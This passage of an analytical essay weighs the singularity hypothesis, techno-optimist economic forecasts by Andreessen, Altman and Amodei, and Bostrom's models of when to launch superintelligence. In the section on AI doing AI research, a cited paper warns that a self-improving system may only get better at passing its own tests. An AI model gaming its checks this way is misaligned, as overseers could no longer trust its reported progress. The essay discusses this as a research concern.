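Bostrom models the rate of progress as optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving a system, divided by recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. To get an intelligence explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which makes *b* equal to 2. He supports this with Moore's law, assuming that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the eighteenfold fall in research productivity shows that effort was far from constant. Thorstad's argument is stronger here, and without the assumption of constant effort, Bostrom's model gives no reason to expect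 intelligence to become infinite in 18 months.

### The replies

*Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author who posts as "cdkg", defends the singularity hypothesis by dividing it into a weak version and a strong one. The weak version faces weaker objections, and Davidson and his co-author consider it nearly as worrying for safety as the strong one. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar conclusion, rating the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finding it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems' abilities in ways that matter for safety.

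Davidson and his co-author also offer a mathematical model that relies on estimates of *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. In the terms used above, *r* is 1/*q*, so growth accelerates if *r* exceeds 1. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum checked their figures for linear programming, a family of algorithms for finding the best way to allocate resources. He read the source's central estimate as 1.08, while the co-author preferred a simpler estimate of 1.66. The 90 per cent range was 0.82 to 2.42.

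With *k* at 0.5, the explosion is about 28 years away if the estimate of 1.08 is right and about 5 years away if the estimate of 1.66 is right. At the bottom of the range, it never comes. These results vary so much that we can conclude little from the available estimates about whether or when an explosion would happen. Linear programming also isn't AI research, so the true figure for AI could be quite different.

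The same commenter disputed the assumption that adding copies of an AI system is like adding human researchers. The co-author asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies would start with the same training but could learn different things, and a company that hired more people instead would soon have to take less talented ones. The commenter agreed that a few Avas would be useful, but he thought a whole company of them would be a "literal groupthink factory" with one person's blind spots, whereas science advances through disagreement. He probably has a point about today's systems, whose copies start out identical, although a company can also run several different models.

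### AI doing AI research in 2026

Much of this argument took place before AI systems did any substantial research. Now that they do some, it matters what would count as evidence for the feedback loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a whole laboratory of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers could improve itself, not just a single program rewriting its own code. This would require the improvements from one cycle to add to the laboratory's capacity to make more. A growing share of work done by AI is not enough to show this. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that the system must check proposed changes against something that tracks real ability, or it may only get better at passing its own tests.

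The same paper describes evidence that would count for or against this requirement. Evidence against it would be a system that trained only on its own output and kept making discoveries, in one field after another, that outsiders could verify. The requirement would gain support if systems with an independent check kept improving where self-training stalled, given the same data and computing power.

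Automating more of the work may also speed up research less than people expect, because of the bottlenecks that Thorstad describes. If AI did a quarter of a laboratory's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" only for a process in which AI systems do most of the work of finding, testing and making successive improvements, with little human direction. By this definition, an AI system that helps with research is not by itself evidence that the process has begun. The paper describes the process as uncertain because current systems still have trouble with long and complex tasks.

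Some critics think the comparison with self-improvement is premature. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (October 2026) considers AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go within a framework that people had designed, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly modifies its own coding software and tests the changes. It finds neither close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. It notes that biologists have spent seventy years trying to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals and have produced many of the components, but not life.

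The comparison is a useful warning against adding up components, but it is not entirely fair. Biologists have to start the process from nothing, whereas AI researchers already improve the tools they work with. It is unclear how the pace will change as machines take over more of this work, a shift that could happen gradually.

Economists have started to study the question directly, as in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026) by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites their report and also an argument that limits on how much research can run in parallel might delay a singularity even after machines have taken over the research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Tim Genewein, Shane Legg and colleagues, accepts that self-improvement could in principle produce growth faster than exponential, but agrees with Thorstad that sustaining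 such growth is a strong assumption. It holds that nobody knows where the frictions will begin, and recommends tracking them, along with how much AI research is done by machines, because this fairly modest effort could greatly improve forecasts.

### Why the same argument leads to opposite conclusions

Good began his paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Many safety critics accept his argument about machines that design better machines, but conclude that early construction could be fatal. They can agree with everything he says about design and still reach this conclusion, because his argument covers only what the machines will be able to do, not how they will use their abilities.

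Chalmers writes that an explosion could cure every known disease and end poverty, or could end the human race. An optimist who expects the machines to serve people counts each year saved as another year with those cures. Someone who doubts this worries that an error in one generation of machines could pass to the next before anyone notices, and that each generation leaves people less time to react. A higher *b* therefore strengthens both cases. The two disagree about whether the machines would be safe and whether more time would help to make them so.

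As a young man, Yudkowsky wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, and Thorstad quotes him calling this "the Interim Meaning of Life." Yudkowsky later argued that superintelligence threatens human survival, and Thorstad credits him and Bostrom with the best-known argument for this view. That argument also starts from the premise that machine intelligence will grow rapidly.

Slower growth would weaken arguments on both sides. Thorstad notes that optimists would have less reason to pay for cryonic freezing in the hope of a digital afterlife, and that companies' runaway profits would be a less urgent problem. Pessimists would find it harder to argue that a single system could take over the world before anyone could respond, since rivals would have time to catch up and governments would have time to learn. But this weakens the pessimists' case only if people use the time. Slower growth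 also barely affects the modest techno-optimist's argument, because a machine can help find a new drug without being able to design its successor.

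## The promised gains in wealth, health and knowledge

Optimists expect AI to improve people's lives by making intelligence cheap. People use intelligence to find medicines, design machines and run organisations, so if it costs much less, they should get more of what it produces. Marc Andreessen, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, all reason this way. They differ over what people need besides intelligence, and the size of the gains depends heavily on the answer. For example, a new drug must be made, tested and delivered to patients before it can cure anyone.

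### Cheap intelligence and cheap energy

In his manifesto, Andreessen argues that smarter machines find better ways to produce energy, and more energy runs more machines. The Free Market Futurist, a sympathetic blog, quotes his wish to put intelligence and energy "in a positive feedback loop, and drive them both to infinity". Bradley (2023), in *“The Techno-Optimist Manifesto” (Marc Andreessen in the energy debate)*, reprints his more specific goal of raising everyone's energy consumption to the level "we" have, then multiplying ours by 1,000, and then everyone else's.

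The average American uses roughly 9 kilowatts of power. If eight billion people each used a thousand times as much, they would need about two-fifths as much power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and nearly all of it would end up as heat. The last stage therefore couldn't happen on this planet. Andreessen may not mean the number literally, and the first stage would do a great deal of good by itself. As he points out, millions of people die each year from the smoke of wood and other fuels they burn at home.

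Marc Andreessen expects most people to benefit through lower prices. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, he tells Pethokoukis that when technology makes something cheaper, "that's the equivalent of everybody getting a raise". But he says this has failed in some industries. A television that covers a whole wall is on its way to costing a hundred dollars, he says, while a four-year degree is on its way to costing a million. Health care, education and housing are much larger than the industries that have advanced quickly, and he thinks their productivity may even be falling.

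Andreessen blames bureaucracy and restrictions on innovation for rising prices in fields such as education. Economists have another explanation, usually named after William Baumol. A seminar takes as many hours of a teacher's time as it did in 1970, but universities have to pay teachers enough to keep them from leaving for industries where productivity has risen. Both explanations are probably partly right. AI could help under either, by cutting paperwork or doing some of the teaching, but it will not lower these prices unless people allow it to be used for that work.

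Altman has argued in several essays that AI can bring abundance. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he imagined the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, a debate prompted by the essay, starts from its more worrying prediction that AI will push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero.

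His *Three Observations* (February 2025) sets out the economics:

- A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, so each equal step in intelligence multiplies the bill by the same factor.
- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.
- The social and economic value of each further step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially.

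Altman concludes that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. His conclusion depends on the third observation, because the first alone would be a reason to stop: each equal improvement requires more money than the last. He supports the second observation with a 150-fold fall in the price of a token, a fragment of text, between early 2023 and mid-2024, but gives no evidence for the third.

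Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He thinks that with both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of the electricity that produces it, and says an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for nearly 20,000 queries. Most of today's cost comes from chips, buildings and staff, and Altman relies on automation to make these cheap too. He imagines that a first million humanoid robots could mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres.

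Altman makes all this conditional on solving the alignment problem first. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Altman's essay still tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be. Someone who shares this concern about safety could still accept Altman's economic claims.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei pays more attention to what intelligence can't do. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), unrelated to the account of Kurzweil with the same title, describes what might happen in the five to ten years after someone builds "powerful AI". He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He later used the same definition to discuss the risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*, so he expects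 the benefits and the dangers to come from the same machines.

He rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. Economists ask how much one more pilot is worth to an air force that is short of planes. Amodei wants people to ask in the same way how much more intelligence is worth when something else is scarce, and he lists what that might be:

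- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and animals age at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even enormous computing power would predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People have laws, habits and governments, which an aligned AI would respect.
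- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Given time, he thinks, intelligence can get round some of these, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals.

Amodei, a former biologist, estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He believes that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He argues that the same few people make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many could have come sooner. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He calls the result of this faster discovery a "compressed 21st century", in which biologists and AI would make 50 to 100 years of progress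 in five to ten. He doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments have to follow others.

This is a serious argument, but the evidence is less clear than he suggests. Scientists who make one great discovery also get the best laboratories and students, which helps them make another. And CRISPR looks like an obvious missed opportunity only in hindsight. In 1990 it was one of many oddities in bacteria, and nobody knew which would justify years of work. An AI could consider all of them, but someone would still have to test the promising ones in the laboratory.

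He is less worried about clinical trials than most people are. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. If AI finds better drugs, the trials should be quicker.

He expects results including an end to most infectious disease, cures for most mental illness, a fall of 95 per cent or more in cancer and a human lifespan of 150 years. He admits that he did not use a rigorous method to draw up the list. Death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades, and he infers that human scientists would eliminate most cancer this century anyway. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 64 per cent in fifty years and 87 per cent in a hundred, so even the full compressed century would fall somewhat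 short of his 95 per cent.

The forecast about lifespan is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years in the twentieth century, and Amodei calls another doubling, to 150, "on trend". He does so even though he acknowledges that the first doubling came mainly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, while the second would require slowing ageing.

He is more hesitant about poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions limit what a clever plan can achieve. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for their economies is growth of 20 per cent a year, twice what several East Asian countries managed in the late twentieth century. At that rate, and with a constant population, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 to about $5,000 in five years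 and $12,400 in ten. The ten-year figure is slightly below China's level when he wrote, around $13,000, although he says the region would match that level within five to ten years.

### What innovators keep

Techno-optimists often add that innovators keep very little of the value they create. Andreessen's manifesto puts their share at about 2 per cent, a figure from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, and calls innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". Cafe Hayek's *That's One Heckuva Rate of Return for 'the People'!* (2018), a letter on an economics blog, similarly interprets the figure to mean that about 98 per cent of the benefits go to the general public.

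Nordhaus estimated the "Schumpeterian profits" of American non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001, meaning the profits that innovators earn beyond the normal return on investment and risk. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises his method. He estimated that innovators capture 7 per cent of an innovation's value in its first year. Their share then shrinks by 20 per cent a year as patents expire and competitors copy them, so it is below 1 per cent after ten years, though the innovation remains useful. Nordhaus put their share over the innovation's whole life at 2.2 per cent, which is about what these two figures give if later benefits are discounted by 9 per cent a year. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the value.

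The result is good evidence that competition passes on most of the gains from technology, but it doesn't fully support Andreessen's argument. It is an average, and NBER notes that the share varies widely. Nobody can keep the benefits of better weather forecasts to himself, while a drug company with a strong patent may keep a good deal. AI companies could resemble either, because rivals copy their methods quickly but few can afford the computers. Nordhaus also counted only the extra profits, so the 2.2 per cent leaves out engineers' salaries and investors' ordinary returns. If AI created $10 trillion of value a year, even 2.2 per cent would be $220 billion.

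Nordhaus also did not subtract harms to third parties. If a new process makes cloth cheaper but poisons a river, his estimate includes the savings but not the damage. The other 98 per cent is therefore a gross figure, and the harms that most worry safety critics would fall on people who never bought the product.

His figure doesn't show who receives the rest either. Cheaper goods help people in proportion to what they buy, so the rich usually gain more in dollars. Someone who loses a job to the same technology may lose far more in pay than he saves from lower prices.

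Nordhaus drew a different lesson, that internet shares rose too much in the late 1990s. A rise of about $6 trillion, close to what happened between 1995 and 2000, would have been justified if the companies had been able to keep 90 per cent of the value they created. On his own estimate, the rise should have been about $400 billion. To do well, an investor in AI companies, such as Andreessen, needs them to keep rather more than 2 per cent of the value they create.

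### Explosive growth and what might hold it back

Economists often describe output with an equation such as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. Doubling the capital raises output by only 26 per cent, because the same workers then have to run twice as many machines. Companies can't manufacture workers, so investment alone brings diminishing returns.

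That would change if AI and robots could do everything workers do, because a company could build labour as well as capital. Doubling both would double output, and people could invest the extra output in more of each. If the new AI workers also did research and raised *A*, each round of investment would yield more than the last.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examined whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold. The world economy grows by around 3 per cent a year, so this would mean growth of about 30 per cent a year, which would make the economy nearly 14 times as large after a decade. They found such growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but thought nobody should be very confident of it.

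The economist Daron Acemoglu gave one of the lowest forecasts in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over just under 5 per cent of the economy's tasks and cut their cost by about 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts across this range and attributes the gap largely to different assumptions. AI researchers tend to expect AGI, while most economists do not. The low forecasts also consider only models from a few years ago, such as GPT-4. Acemoglu's estimate therefore looks too low for 2026 systems, but for the near term it is still right to ask, as he does, how much of the economy's work AI makes cheaper and by how much.

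The high forecast depends on machines replacing people in nearly everything. If they replace people in only part of the work, the rest becomes a bottleneck. Suppose that medical progress needs thinking, *C*, and physical experiments, *P*, and that both start at 1. A standard formula for combining them is

*Y* = (½*C*^*ρ* + ½*P*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. Demirer and colleagues estimated this measure for software. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *C* × *P*. The table shows how much faster progress becomes if AI multiplies the amount of thinking while the number of experiments stays the same.

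| *σ* | 10 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

When *σ* is 0.5, even unlimited intelligence only doubles the pace of progress. After a hundredfold increase in thinking, a laboratory would gain almost nothing from a second hundredfold increase, but it could nearly double its pace by doubling its experiments.

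Amodei expects biology to accelerate at least tenfold. If AI supplied a hundred times as much thinking, that would require *σ* to be about 1, unless AI also increased the number of experiments. He expects some increase in experiments, through better tools and many projects running in parallel. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 for *σ* suggests a much smaller acceleration, but it concerns software developers who had only recently adopted AI. People usually find it easier to substitute one input for another once they have had years to reorganise their work.

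Altman's robots would address the same problem by multiplying physical inputs as well as thinking. If they worked as well as he hopes, explosive growth might follow. But something would still be scarce eventually, perhaps land or regulatory approval. If other inputs can't easily replace it, as in the rows of the table where *σ* is below 1, that shortage alone would cap the gain.

### What AI had delivered by late 2026

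Mathematics should show the effect of cheap intelligence first, because it needs few experiments. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the manuscripts include a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

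Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step and accept a proof only if the logic holds. The check doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the theorem in the title, or that the theorem matters, so mathematicians still have to read the papers, and they had barely started by 7 October. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and the Hodge proof did not go through the company's standard procedure. In 2025 Altman predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems able to find new insights, and he was right if even a modest share of the manuscripts hold up.

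In biology, researchers have already disputed a claim of discovery. Reuters reported the company's announcement in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (September 2026). The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The dispute over credit matters to anyone who wants to know how far AI speeds up research, even though patients won't care who gets it. If the group had nearly finished, Claude may have saved it weeks rather than years.

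AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has much better support. It did well in a blind contest that compares predictions with structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Machines of Loving Grace* treats it as a proof of principle, though Amodei accepts that both the tool and the problem are narrow.

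Drugs take longer to develop because they must be tested in patients, even if AI shortens the search for them. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial of rentosertib in 71 patients with a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine had used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule. After twelve weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of about 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen by about 20 in those on a placebo. The trial was small, mainly tested safety, and was sponsored by the drug's owner, so larger trials will have to confirm the benefit.

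Businesses report using AI widely but profiting from it less than one might expect. McKinsey (August 2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 per cent. Bottlenecks are one explanation. Another is that competition forced firms to pass the savings on to customers, as Nordhaus's work would lead people to expect, in which case profits would be a poor measure of the benefit. The survey doesn't show whether the effect grew at firms that already had one. It is weak evidence against large long-run gains, but it suggests that few companies had quickly turned AI into profit.

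### Whether the gains would be shared

Cheap intelligence could make a country much richer while many of its people gain little. O'Neill and colleagues quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers, causing massive unemployment and soaring profits. Hinton blames capitalism, not AI. O'Neill and colleagues agree and add that poor countries already supply much of the low-paid data work, while a few companies in rich countries take most of the value.

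Andreessen answers that prices will fall for everyone. But Altman concedes in *Three Observations* that luxury goods and land may become much more expensive, so a family that rents its home could still end up worse off.

Amodei separates access to new technology from the distribution of wealth. He is fairly optimistic about access in rich countries, because mobile phones also began as a luxury and soon reached almost everyone, and because voters would demand treatments that work. He finds the distribution of wealth a harder problem. He expects AI eventually to become so cheap that most people may no longer earn a living from their work, and he admits that nobody has yet described a good replacement for the present economy.

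Altman has moved further from Andreessen. In *Three Observations* he denies that technology by itself makes people more equal, and he suggests giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allowance of AI to use. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* that Altman said in March that nobody knew what to do about the shift from labour to capital.

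A month later, OpenAI's paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* recommended higher taxes on corporate income, among other ways to move the tax burden from labour to capital (Angelo, 2026). Fortune (2026) considers a public wealth fund the most radical of its ideas. AI companies would provide part of the money, and the fund would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to American citizens.

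A fund like this could share the gains widely within the United States, but it would not help the poor countries that Amodei worries about. Governments would also have to create it over the objections of those who would pay for it. Altman and Amodei both rely on politics to spread the gains, whereas Andreessen relies on markets and rejects a universal income.

### Whether growth makes people better off

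O'Neill and colleagues are post-growth researchers, who think rich countries should stop treating economic growth as a goal. They argue that extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs. They also point to the rebound effect. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners usually make more goods instead of saving materials. Growth driven by AI could therefore do enormous environmental damage even as technology becomes cleaner.

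The claim about income is too strong. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) found in *Income and emotional well-being* that happiness keeps rising with income for most people, well beyond what they need to live on, though it levels off among the unhappiest. Each doubling of income brings roughly the same improvement, so an extra $1,000 raises a poor person's happiness far more than a rich person's. These findings support both the optimists' view that growth matters and their critics' view that its distribution matters.

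The objection about wellbeing weakens Andreessen's case for a thousandfold increase in energy more than it weakens Amodei's case for preventing disease, because preventing malaria is good for a child whatever it does to national income. O'Neill and colleagues cite a review of studies of AI and wellbeing that found the most positive views on income, health and cognitive abilities, and the most negative on inequality, employment and social relationships. If those views are right, people could become lonelier even as their health and incomes improve.

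Optimists disagree about whether people's choices show what is good for them. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that people plainly love new technology, since even its critics spend their time tapping on their iPhones. Altman, by contrast, calls social media feeds an example of misaligned AI, because they keep people scrolling by exploiting short-term preferences that conflict with what they want in the long run. On his view, a company could sell a lot of AI and raise national income without improving its customers' lives.

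Some critics fear that people would lose their purpose along with their work. Altman thinks people will invent new things to do, and that a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago would consider most of today's jobs fake. Amodei answers that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He enjoys swimming and video games even though others are better at them, and he thinks people find meaning mainly in each other. His answer is reasonable for someone with a secure income and plenty of friends, but less comforting to people who get their friends, routine and standing from a job.

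## The cost of delay against the risk of haste

In his October manifesto, Andreessen writes that slowing AI "will cost lives", and that letting people die by preventing an AI that could have saved them "is a form of murder". TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* lists deaths he thinks AI could prevent, including those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

He is right that delay can have victims. If AI would have led to a cure in 2035 and a moratorium pushes it back to 2036, everyone who dies of the disease in between has lost as much as someone killed by a faulty machine. These people are easy to overlook because nobody will know who they were.

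How many deaths a delay would cause depends on what people slow down. 404 Media accuses Andreessen of attacking a strawman, and Fortune (2023) asks whether anyone seriously wants to slow AI in science and medicine. Self-driving cars and AlphaFold don't require superintelligence, so a pause on only the most capable general systems might delay few of the benefits on Andreessen's list. An optimist can answer that the largest gains, such as an end to ageing, probably depend on those systems.

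### The charge of murder

"Murder" is the wrong word for delaying AI to make it safer, because a murderer intends a death as well as causing it, and a government that delays AI for this reason doesn't intend anyone to die. Even the weaker charge, that the government is responsible for the deaths, requires a duty and a known causal link.

For a delay to have caused these deaths, someone would otherwise have had to build the system, the system would have had to find the cure, and the cure would have had to pass its trials and reach the patients. This is likely enough for some diseases that a government should take the deaths into account, but nobody can know whom a system that was never built would have saved.

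An investor who declines to fund a cancer drug doesn't kill the people it would have cured. Andreessen could reply that a government that bans AI does more than withhold help, because it stops other people from helping. Someone who holds back a lifeguard is much more to blame for a drowning than someone who stays on the beach. But people may stop a rescuer who endangers others, such as an ambulance driver who wants to take a short cut through a crowded market. Whether a government may hold AI back therefore depends on how dangerous AI is, and Andreessen's charge rests on his assumption that the danger is too small to justify doing so.

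Utilitarians, who judge actions only by their effects on wellbeing, may see no moral difference between killing people and failing to save them. To them, a needless delay could be as bad as murder. But the same standard would condemn a reckless launch, so they would have to compare the deaths caused by delay with those caused by haste.

### The break-even point

Let *R* be the amount by which a year's delay lowers the probability of human extinction, and *N* the number of people alive. Let *D* be the number of deaths a year, and *f* the fraction of them that AI would prevent. Delay saves lives on balance if

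*R* × *N* > *f* × *D*

About 8.2 billion people are alive, and about 60 million die each year. If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.73 percentage points (60 million divided by 8.2 billion). If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the break-even point is about 0.07 percentage points.

This argument applies even if the cures took twenty years to spread, because a year's delay in AI would shift the whole schedule by a year. The total loss would still be the number of deaths the cures would prevent in a year once fully spread. But the argument assumes that nothing else holds the cures up. If clinical trials were the bottleneck anyway, AI might arrive a year late and the cures only a few months late.

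Counting deaths also gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at five. In an extinction, the average living person would lose about 40 years of life. If AI's cures gave each person they saved only ten more years, counting years of life instead of deaths would lower the break-even point from 0.73 to about 0.18 percentage points. If AI ended ageing, everyone who died during the delay or in an extinction would lose centuries of life, and the break-even point would return to about 0.73.

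### Counting people who do not exist yet

The calculation so far counts only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent future people from living. If there would otherwise be 100 billion of them, roughly as many as have ever lived, the break-even point falls from 0.73 to about 0.055 percentage points. With ten trillion, it falls to 0.0006 percentage points.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with an argument for speed that goes far beyond Andreessen's. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. With very advanced technology, the resources around each star might support 10^42 computer operations per second, while a human brain needs about 10^17 or fewer. The supercluster could therefore support about 10^38 simulated human lives per century, and each second of delay in settling it loses about 10^29 of them. Even if Bostrom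 counts only biological people, at ten billion per star, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that people should put safety first, and he tells utilitarians to simplify their aim to "Minimize existential risk!" Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can affect the timing of settlement only by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay at least that long. Likewise, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

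This conclusion assumes that creating a happy life is a benefit comparable to saving one. Many people reject this. On a person-affecting view, people's obligations are mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway, so failing to create someone wrongs nobody. Extinction is terrible on this view because of what it does to those who die.

Bostrom considers the person-affecting view near the end of the 2003 paper. If none of the six billion people alive at the time will share in the distant future, extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of them. He compares the size of this disaster to that of poverty, hunger and disease. But he thinks it would be overconfident to put their chance of living long enough to benefit from advanced technology below about 1 per cent. Given that chance, they would lose an enormous amount if humanity went extinct, or if they died of old age before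 the technology arrived. He concludes that a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance speed against safety, but doesn't calculate the balance.

### Bostrom's case for launching soon

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates when to build superintelligence, considering only the interests of people alive today. It responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since 170,000 people already die every day. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

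His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

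which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent limit is arithmetically correct, but it compares launching immediately with never building superintelligence, which few people want. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually. It is more useful to compare launching now with launching later, when safety research may have lowered the risk.

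For this, Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant rate *m*₀ of 1 in 40 a year before the launch and *m*₁ of 1 in 1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe falls at a steady proportional rate *r* as safety work advances. His solution amounts to a rule that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

and then launch. Up to that point, another year of waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe by enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. The table gives some of the best waiting times from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A yearly fall of 10 per cent means that a risk of 20 per cent drops to 18 after one year.

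| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best only when the risk is high and safety research lowers it at a moderate pace. If the research works very quickly, a short wait is enough. If it achieves nothing, waiting only adds deaths, and in Bostrom's model it is best to launch immediately even at a risk of 95 per cent.

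He then varies the assumptions. In one case, the risk is 20 per cent now and falls by a tenth each year, and the best wait is eight months. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best wait rises to 2.6 years, because distant centuries of life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch at once. If, in addition, extra years of life are worth somewhat less the more of them a person has, the best wait is 1.1 years, and the launch would still carry an 18 per cent chance of killing everyone.

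### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom's fuller model gives less support to simply rushing. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have an AGI to study, then slow down after they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety work lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year until it arrives. The rate then rises to 70 per cent a year for a few months, drops to 25 per cent for the following year, and falls further after that. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the risk today is 20 per cent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent.

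If developers can also shorten the five years, then at either level of risk they should build AGI as soon as possible and pause for 1.3 years before deploying it. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice conflicts with Andreessen's claim that any slowdown is a kind of murder, and with the view that people should slow down now.

Safety research could plausibly speed up after AGI, but Bostrom chose his rates of progress as illustrations. The case for hurrying towards AGI depends on researchers making rapid safety progress once they have it, and on a company that has just built AGI holding it back for more than a year.

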